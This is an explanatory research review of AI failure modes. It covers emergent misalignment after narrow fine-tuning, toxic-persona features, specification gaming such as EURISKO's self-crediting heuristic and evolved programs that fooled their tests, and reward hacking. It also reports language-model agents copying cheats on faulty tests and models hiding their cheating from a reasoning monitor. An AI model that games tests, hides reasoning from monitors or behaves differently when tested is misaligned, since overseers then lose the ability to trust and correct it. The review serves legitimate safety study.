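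Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in the image network ResNet-18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They estimated superposition from the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few directions at a time. The error was lower for the more robust versions, which fits the theory. But it might also be lower for a network whose activity varied along fewer directions, even if its features overlapped just as much.

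Logistic regression and decision trees also have adversarial examples, though neither has a hidden layer that could hold features in superposition. Superposition can therefore be at most an additional cause of adversarial examples in networks. No one yet knows how much it contributes in full-sized networks.

### How mixed are individual neurons?

Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped make that case, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

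On this account, a neuron that seems to mix concepts has usually grown outwards from one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. The essay is a self-described working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

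A different measurement supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only at what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron, for instance, makes the same contribution, the name "John", for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

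Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nanda also worries a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something quite different in combination with others. Combinations get larger in bigger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each piece of text for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

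A network can have overlapping directions even when each of its neurons has a clear job. A language model's neurons all add their output to a shared list of numbers that runs through the layers. Stevinson and colleagues point out that in Llama 3 8B this list has 4,096 dimensions, and the model uses it to select from more than 128,000 words and word fragments. The directions for that many words and fragments can't all be at right angles to each other, however clear each neuron's job is.

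The new findings weaken the idea that networks pack unrelated things together arbitrarily. Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers are further evidence against it, since their class directions overlapped most for classes that looked alike, such as cats and dogs. If overlap follows resemblance, changing one feature should mostly affect related ones, although features that are related in a network may not seem related to a person.

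### Insecure code and bad answers to everything else

An adversarial example affects one input at a time. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, changes the weights the model uses for every later input, so its side effects can last.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. Broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. As Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Betley and colleagues had fixed the wider set in advance, so 6%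 is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on nearly identical vulnerable code, but the requests asked for it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code can't have been the whole cause.

There are two main explanations. In the first, bad code is evidence that its author is careless or malicious, so training shifts the model towards representing such an author. The model uses that representation on every subject, so its behaviour changes everywhere. When the bad code is written for teaching, it has an innocent explanation, and the representation doesn't need to shift. In the second, training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of them also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Superposition could cause this overlap. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment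 with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that a dataset is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones in the network's internal space.

Training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote sets of 6,000 wrong answers on each of eight other subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

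The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so fine-tuning wasn't simply undoing safety training. It also appeared in a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, that received no bad answers to imitate, only a higher score whenever its own answer was wrong. (Training on real coding tasks that rewarded cheating had a narrower effect, with more deception but no broad misalignment.)

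It is less clear how easily the effect appears in other models. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein that largely failed to reproduce it in openly available models, but Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four such models they tried. The details of the fine-tuning seem to matter a lot.

### Turning single features up and down

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. For each of the top 1,000, they added the feature's direction to the original model's activity and checked whether its answers became misaligned. For each of the ten strongest, they also subtracted the direction from the misaligned models' activity. They then read the texts that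 activated each feature most.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal advice but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Emergent misalignment is therefore unlikely to be a single change from good to evil.

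In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four openly available models. The table shows the highest rate of misaligned answers they got by adding one feature, alongside the highest rate after fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice.

| Model | Most effective feature | Adding the feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
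| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

These features were the most effective of 126 candidates, which Vetter and colleagues picked by reading descriptions of the features that had changed. Only about a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment, and features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did. The highest misalignment rate per feature averaged 2.2% to 4.6% for the candidates and 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features. These averages cover the three smaller models and exclude Gemma 3 27B, where the 62% occurred.

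Adding one feature at high strength puts a model into a state that training might never produce. Such an experiment shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning causes them in the same way. How much a feature had changed during fine-tuning didn't predict how much misalignment it caused when added. The experiments that suppressed misalignment are more informative because they started with models that fine-tuning had already misaligned. For example, strengthening a Llama feature for the assistant's role, which fine-tuning had weakened, cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in the model trained on bad medical advice.

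Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for the text that activates these features most. Villains, domination and manipulation came up repeatedly. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, even after a program had converted the pages into questions and answers, and in the 4.6% case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with most answers still coherent. At the same training settings, questions and answers based on random pages produced 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributes, but the text must also be in a suitable form. The researchers raise the possibility that fine-tuning only attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, rather than creating a new one.

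### Blocking a persona during training

If the character exists beforehand, it should be detectable in a model that nobody has misaligned yet. In July 2026, Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose layers share a list of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity over those words came from the description of the speaker.

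Nadaf did this separately for four subjects, including code and sport, and kept the four directions that captured most of the difference in each. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped across subjects 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model seems to represent a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the subject. The shared part also lay mostly outside a comparable subspace for writing style.

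The next step was to fine-tune the model on narrow bad advice while blocking this subspace. If h is the model's activity at a given layer and the columns of U are the subspace's directions, the operation replaces h with

h − UUᵀh

which removes everything along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Nadaf applied it at every pass through the model during training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

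Nadaf then added the subspace's direction to the original model in increasing amounts. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random direction had no such effect at any strength. The subspace was recorded before the fine-tuning experiments began, so it cannot merely describe damage found afterwards.

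Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace after fine-tuning, only about 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The finished model may also express the behaviour through other routes, or blocking the subspace may be less effective at that stage.

Nadaf's study covers only one model, and its random subspace matched the persona subspace in size but not necessarily in how much of the model's activity it carried. Blocking the persona subspace also lowered the model's score for giving the bad advice it was training on from 0.902 to 0. Part of that drop follows from the scoring, which used the same alignment ratings for this narrow behaviour and for broader misalignment. Even so, the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to play a bad character at all.

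The model's answers didn't show the contrast with teaching material, which supports the explanation about authors, either. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and versions fine-tuned on the same code presented as teaching material gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf found the expected contrast only in a more sensitive measure, the model's relative probability of giving prepared misaligned and aligned answers. There is thus good evidence that blocking and adding the subspace can control misalignment in this model, but weaker evidence for the explanation about authors.

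In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned models, with the same neurons before fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions learned in pre-training.

### Good examples spread too

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also improve a model's behaviour more broadly. After training on insecure code had misaligned GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps, using about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

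On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but a few had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples apparently suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

In this experiment, a model that had behaved well became misaligned after further training on only 6,000 examples. Its quick recovery doesn't show that a few hundred good examples would correct a model whose bad behaviour came from its main training.

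### Whether the spread needs learned features

Large language models learn their features and use one set of weights for programming, medicine and everything else. Either property might explain why bad behaviour spreads from one subject to another. A small calculation with fixed features helps to distinguish the two explanations.

In logistic regression, a training step on input x moves each weight by an amount proportional to that feature's value in x. The score of another input x′ therefore changes by

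−η · e · φ(x)·φ(x′)

where η is the step size, e is the model's error on x, and φ(x)·φ(x′) measures how much the features of the two inputs overlap. Training on one subject affects another whenever that overlap isn't zero, whether a person specified the features or a network learned them.

Suppose a program uses logistic regression to choose between a careful and a reckless answer. It uses three features of the reckless answer, all specified by a person: that it concerns code, that it concerns medicine, and that it is reckless. The first two have a weight of 0 and the third has a weight of −4, so the program picks the reckless answer 1.8% of the time on either subject. An engineer then trains it on code until it picks the reckless answer 90% of the time. The weights for code and recklessness receive the same correction at every step, so each rises by about 3.1. Recklessness now has a weight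 of −0.9, so the program gives reckless medical answers 29% of the time, even though the engineer used no medical examples.

The contrast with teaching material is also easy to reproduce. If the program doesn't classify insecure code as reckless when it is requested for a course, training on these examples changes only the weight for code, and the medical rate stays at 1.8%.

Spread of this kind therefore requires one model that serves several subjects and at least one feature that they share, but the features don't have to be learned. In a language model, the sharing alone seems to produce some spread. Nadaf measured how far the first step of fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards misaligned answers, and even training on ordinary, harmless conversation moved it in that direction. Insecure code moved it further than the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference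 was only about 7% of the movement the two shared.

The calculation shows what can happen in a fixed-feature model, but not how often it does. The experiments of Wang, Vetter, Nadaf and their colleagues can't answer that question, because every model they used had both learned features and many tasks. A recursive feature machine could help separate the effects of feature learning from those of training on many tasks, because it works with or without feature learning. Researchers could train one on several subjects at once, retrain it on bad examples from one of them, and measure the errors on the others with feature learning off and then on. Training a separate model for each subject would show how much of the effect disappears when the subjects no longer share weights.

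A change can spread in a similar way in rule-based systems. If a bank's loan, card and fraud programs all use one rule to define a risky customer, editing that rule for loans also affects cards and fraud. But the programmer can search for every program that uses the rule before changing it. In the logistic example, too, a reviewer could read the three features and foresee that training on code might affect medicine. By contrast, nobody wrote a toxic persona into GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues identified it by comparing the model before and after it became misaligned. Once they knew which feature to watch, they could detect a rise in its activity when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model's answers still passed the test for misalignment.

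## Experiments on systems that exploit or misread their objective

GPT-4o became misaligned after researchers gave it bad answers to imitate. A system can also go wrong without bad examples if its designers score it on the wrong thing. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is correct, but the system learns to pursue a different goal that earned the same score in training. Specification gaming occurs in programs without neural networks, whereas nearly all the evidence on goal misgeneralisation comes from deep networks.

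### A rule that took credit for discoveries

Douglas Lenat built the program EURISKO at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Its heuristics could operate on other heuristics, so the program wrote new ones and revised old ones. It gave each heuristic a Worth from 0 to 1,000 to reflect how useful it had been. A fleet that EURISKO designed won a national tournament of a space war game in 1981, and another won in 1982 under changed rules.

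In *EURISKO*, Lenat reported in 1983 that one of the first heuristics the program wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. The researchers couldn't see at first what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Preventing this kind of exploit was harder than spotting it, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could also have changed any safeguard. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

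H59 was an explicit rule that a person could read, but understanding it still took careful monitoring. It only partly fits the category of rule-based systems, because people wrote EURISKO's first rules and its search procedure, but the program wrote H59 itself. A program with fixed rules could not have done this.

### Programs that evolved to pass their tests

An evolutionary algorithm makes many randomly changed copies of candidate programs, scores each with a "fitness function", and makes more copies of those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what can happen when that score is slightly wrong.

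In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software that brakes an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving their code, scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and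 the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others.

Systems without neural networks can even behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test by chance.

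Lehman and colleagues' collection shows that such failures don't require deep learning. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers chose its stories from 90 submissions.

### Why a better search finds more loopholes

In all of these cases a procedure generated many candidates and favoured the ones with the highest scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an imperfect score as a mixture,

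r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is an irrelevant property that the score also rewards, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the score matches what people want.

Suppose α is 0.8. A good answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 scores 0.76, while an answer that exploits a loophole, with q = 0.1 and s = 4, scores 0.88. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits the loophole, a search that tries ten candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one, and a search that tries 10,000 is almost certain to find one. Both searches use the same flawed score, but only the larger one reliably ends with the bad answer.

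Writing a score with no loopholes is very difficult. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Skalse and colleagues about pairs of scores, such as the one designers want to raise and the one they measure. A pair is unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise one score while lowering the other. If a system can choose its actions at random in any proportions, two scores that rank behaviours differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant score is useless as an objective. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the system has a more limited set of behaviours, so restricting what a system can do may make a rough score safe to use.

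This result concerns scores and behaviours, so it applies whether a system uses hand-written rules, evolved code or a neural network.

### Larger networks and lower true scores

People usually call specification gaming "reward hacking" when it happens in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether reward hacking becomes more common as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood sugar control and the video game Riverraid. They then trained agents on these rewards and measured how the agents did on the "true" reward, the one the designer cared about. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

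In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Cars on the highway outnumbered those on the ramp and never had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

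Stopping the car on the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and all ten travel at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If the ramp car stops and the others travel at 25, the average is 22.5. A hand-written program that compared these two options by average speed would also stop the car, but the large networks found this option without anyone listing it for them.

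In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. An engineer who tested only smaller networks and extended the trend would not have predicted these drops.

Factors other than size also mattered. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the reward it was trained on about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then reduced the true reward. Pan and colleagues group these factors together as "optimization power", meaning the range of behaviours that training can reach.

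They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector they tried scored under 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Two of the five cases are less clear examples of gaming. The blood sugar agent's reward measured only the patient's health risk. A larger network reduced that risk further but used more insulin, so it did worse on the true reward, which measured the cost to a poorer patient. The COVID agent's reward left out the political drawbacks of early restrictions. Both agents optimized the rewards they were given, and someone else might have chosen those rewards deliberately.

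In the other four of the nine cases, the true reward didn't fall as networks grew. For example, Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also earned more points because they flew better. Every agent was a neural network, so the study shows that reward gaming can grow with capability, but not that it grows faster in networks than in other systems.

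### Language models that copy a cheat

Language-model agents now write much of their code to pass automatic tests. They can cheat by writing a program that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

Training a model not to cheat can make its cheating harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading the model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's assessment part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

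Vaid cites work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a model that learns reward hacking on some tasks can also misbehave on unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they rewarded cheating on coding tasks, so how far the misbehaviour spreads probably depends on the details of the training.

Vaid's own experiments, from November 2026, involved no training and used 20,111 agents running six leading models. The agents received programming problems that included one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

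Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents running the same model, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One possible reason is that agents treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid told agents working alone that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and no such statement. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

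But 68% is still high, so permission can't be the whole explanation. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Cheating carried over to new tasks, though not always. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The effect therefore seems to come mostly from the text of the conversation, which a new agent doesn't receive. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the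 rest. When these networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Cheating rates also differed greatly between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9% with none. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So large language models don't have to fail this way. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

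In an evolutionary algorithm, an exploit spreads because the algorithm copies the code that scored well. Vaid's agents had fixed weights and only had to read an example of an exploit to start cheating. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Picking up an exploit this way depends on in-context learning, which neither logistic regression nor an evolved sorting program has. This is the clearest thing that large learned networks add to specification gaming, because one agent's exploit can change another's behaviour without further training.

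Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Companies and outside testers have also reported agents acting outside their permitted tasks on real computer systems, but those incidents lack control groups to isolate the cause.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a failure in which an agent scores badly on its stated objective even though that objective is correct. This differs from reward gaming, in which the agent scores well on the stated objective.

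One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers generated many different levels so that the agent couldn't memorise a sequence of moves. For testing, they put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

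"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. Both goals are in this set, so training alone doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue in new levels.

More varied training helps, just as adding newer mail to the training data helps the spam filter. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

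The cause is also the same as for a shortcut in a classifier. Position predicted the reward in training, much as the watermark predicted horses. The two systems differ in how much skill they keep when the cue stops working. A classifier that relies on a watermark gives a wrong label, and it's hard to say whether it has the wrong goal or can't recognise horses. The CoinRun agent makes a long series of well-chosen moves towards the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argue that this can be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

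They also proposed telling the two failures apart by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a fixed policy that has no goal. They tested this in a small grid world. For a path to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 and 30, so the path was about e¹⁵·⁹, or 8 million, times more probable for an agent with a goal. For a path that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the policy without a goal.

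*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, scoring a failing agent on the goal it appears to be pursuing. A high score means the agent hasn't lost its skill. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems at once if its designers specify the wrong goal and it then misgeneralises that goal.

### Looking for the same failure in simpler agents

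Clear demonstrations without neural networks are hard to find. The grid world of Langosco and colleagues isn't one, because they generated its paths themselves instead of training an agent.

Tabular agents should provide few examples of generalising to the wrong goal, because they store a separate value for every situation and don't generalise from one to another. If the coin's position is part of the situation, moving the coin puts the agent in situations it has learned nothing about, so it acts arbitrarily. If the coin's position isn't included, the agent can't respond to the coin at all.

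An agent with hand-specified features can generalise, and a small calculation shows how this could go wrong. Suppose an agent in a corridor chooses between left and right. The first feature is +1 if moving right brings the agent closer to the coin and −1 if it takes the agent further away. The second feature is positive because moving right always brings the agent closer to the right-hand end. Its value is +2 because the programmer happened to record it on a larger scale. The agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum of the two features.

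In training, the coin is always on the right, so the features are always 1 and 2. If the weights start at zero, every update raises them in that ratio, so they become k and 2k. Then z is k + 4k = 5k, and training until the agent goes right 95% of the time gives k ≈ 0.59. If someone then puts the coin on the left, z becomes −k + 4k = 3k, and the agent still goes right about 85% of the time.

So this doesn't require learned features. But walking along a corridor takes very little skill, and "always go right" describes the agent's behavior as well as any goal does. A convincing demonstration would need a simple agent with more skills to retain.

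In the video game Pong, the computer opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that deep agents with high scores couldn't catch the ball when the researchers hid the opponent. Agents that received human-specified features, such as the positions of objects and the distances between them, could learn the same shortcut. The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent's position from the features used to calculate distances. An engineer can't do this as easily with a network that learns from raw pixels.

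Pong is still not a clean example, because an agent that can't catch the ball may have lost its skill rather than kept it and used it for another goal, and the agents with specified features also learned their moves with a small neural network. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) turned game-playing agents into short decision-tree programs that people could read and edit to correct misaligned behaviour. But the trees learned by imitating neural networks, so any wrong goal in them could have come from those networks.

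### Which wrong goal an agent learns

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with over 1,000 agents. It attributes the preference to agents detecting the object through one colour channel of the image, and finds that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Changing only the random seed and retraining could produce a different preference.

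A trained agent's preferences can still be quite orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach either one object, such as a red cross, or two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. They used some of the pairs to calculate a score for every object, assuming that the probability of an agent choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Although training had not required consistent choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

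In these mazes shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If both objects shared a feature, the agent preferred that feature more strongly and the second object's new feature less strongly, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences. Knowing only the last objective an agent trained on therefore isn't enough to predict what it will pursue elsewhere.

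### Models that might optimise for a goal of their own

"Go to the end of the level" describes what the CoinRun agent does, but the agent doesn't necessarily store that goal internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered models that do contain a goal. Training is a search through possible parameters, which they call the base optimiser. They argue that the resulting network could itself run a search, considering possible actions and choosing the one that does best on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Most networks needn't be mesa-optimisers. An image classifier, for example, generally doesn't run a search of its own, although it was produced by one.

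The argument's premise is that some parameter settings of a flexible model carry out a search. Training might favour those settings, because a search can find good actions in situations that fixed responses don't cover. But training rewards a model only for its actions, so two models with different internal objectives earn the same reward if they act alike. Designers could then specify the reward perfectly and still get a model that capably pursues a different objective.

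Only the premise about search depends on learned internals. Logistic regression has no room for a search procedure. A chess program searches, but a person wrote its scoring rule and can read it. A model can learn to search only if training determines the steps of its computation, not just the weights on given features. Neural networks allow this, but evolved computer code could too, so the argument isn't strictly limited to deep learning. Langosco and colleagues mention a parallel in human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

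They also point out that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a learned search, and that their experiments don't demonstrate one. An agent can run to the right without comparing any plans. Under a broad enough definition of optimisation, such an agent would be a mesa-optimiser, but calling it one would add little to a description of its behaviour.

One of their experiments is also evidence against the idea that the CoinRun agent had a single stored goal. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

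Brown and Young's results fit the idea of an internal goal better, because their agents' choices were mostly consistent. But a network could produce the same choices without any search, by reacting more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others. Brown and Young predicted much of their agents' behaviour with a model of only a few variables. Neither study settles whether training produces mesa-optimisers. To find out, researchers would need to find the part of a network that compares possible actions, change the objective it uses, and check whether the agent then pursues the new objective in mazes it has never seen.

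## Failure records of systems in use

Researchers design mazes and faulty tests to bring out a failure they already have in mind. But when a system fails in a hospital or on a road, investigators start from the harm and work backwards, usually with no second system for comparison. Their findings are poor evidence of how often each kind of AI fails, but much better evidence of how long a fault lasted, how many people it reached and what it took to stop it.

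### Two weeks of tetracycline

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors entered symptoms and laboratory results, and the program matched them against its rules to recommend antibiotics. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) reported that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than practising doctors and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

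McCarthy also gave an example of MYCIN's limits. If a doctor enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

This can happen even when every rule is correct. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death, so it couldn't compare how fast a drug works with how fast a disease kills.

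MYCIN's list of bacteria included the one that causes cholera, so an ordinary entry triggered the fault, and the program gave its advice without any warning. Entering the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease was safer. Scientists identified it only after the programmers had finished MYCIN, so MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", and a doctor could see that the program didn't cover the disease.

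The same gap affects every infection in which something other than the bacteria threatens the patient first. A programmer could fix the cholera case by adding one rule, but would have to foresee each of the other cases. The gap harmed no patients, because MYCIN never went into routine use. McCarthy also expected that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea and to look elsewhere for instructions.

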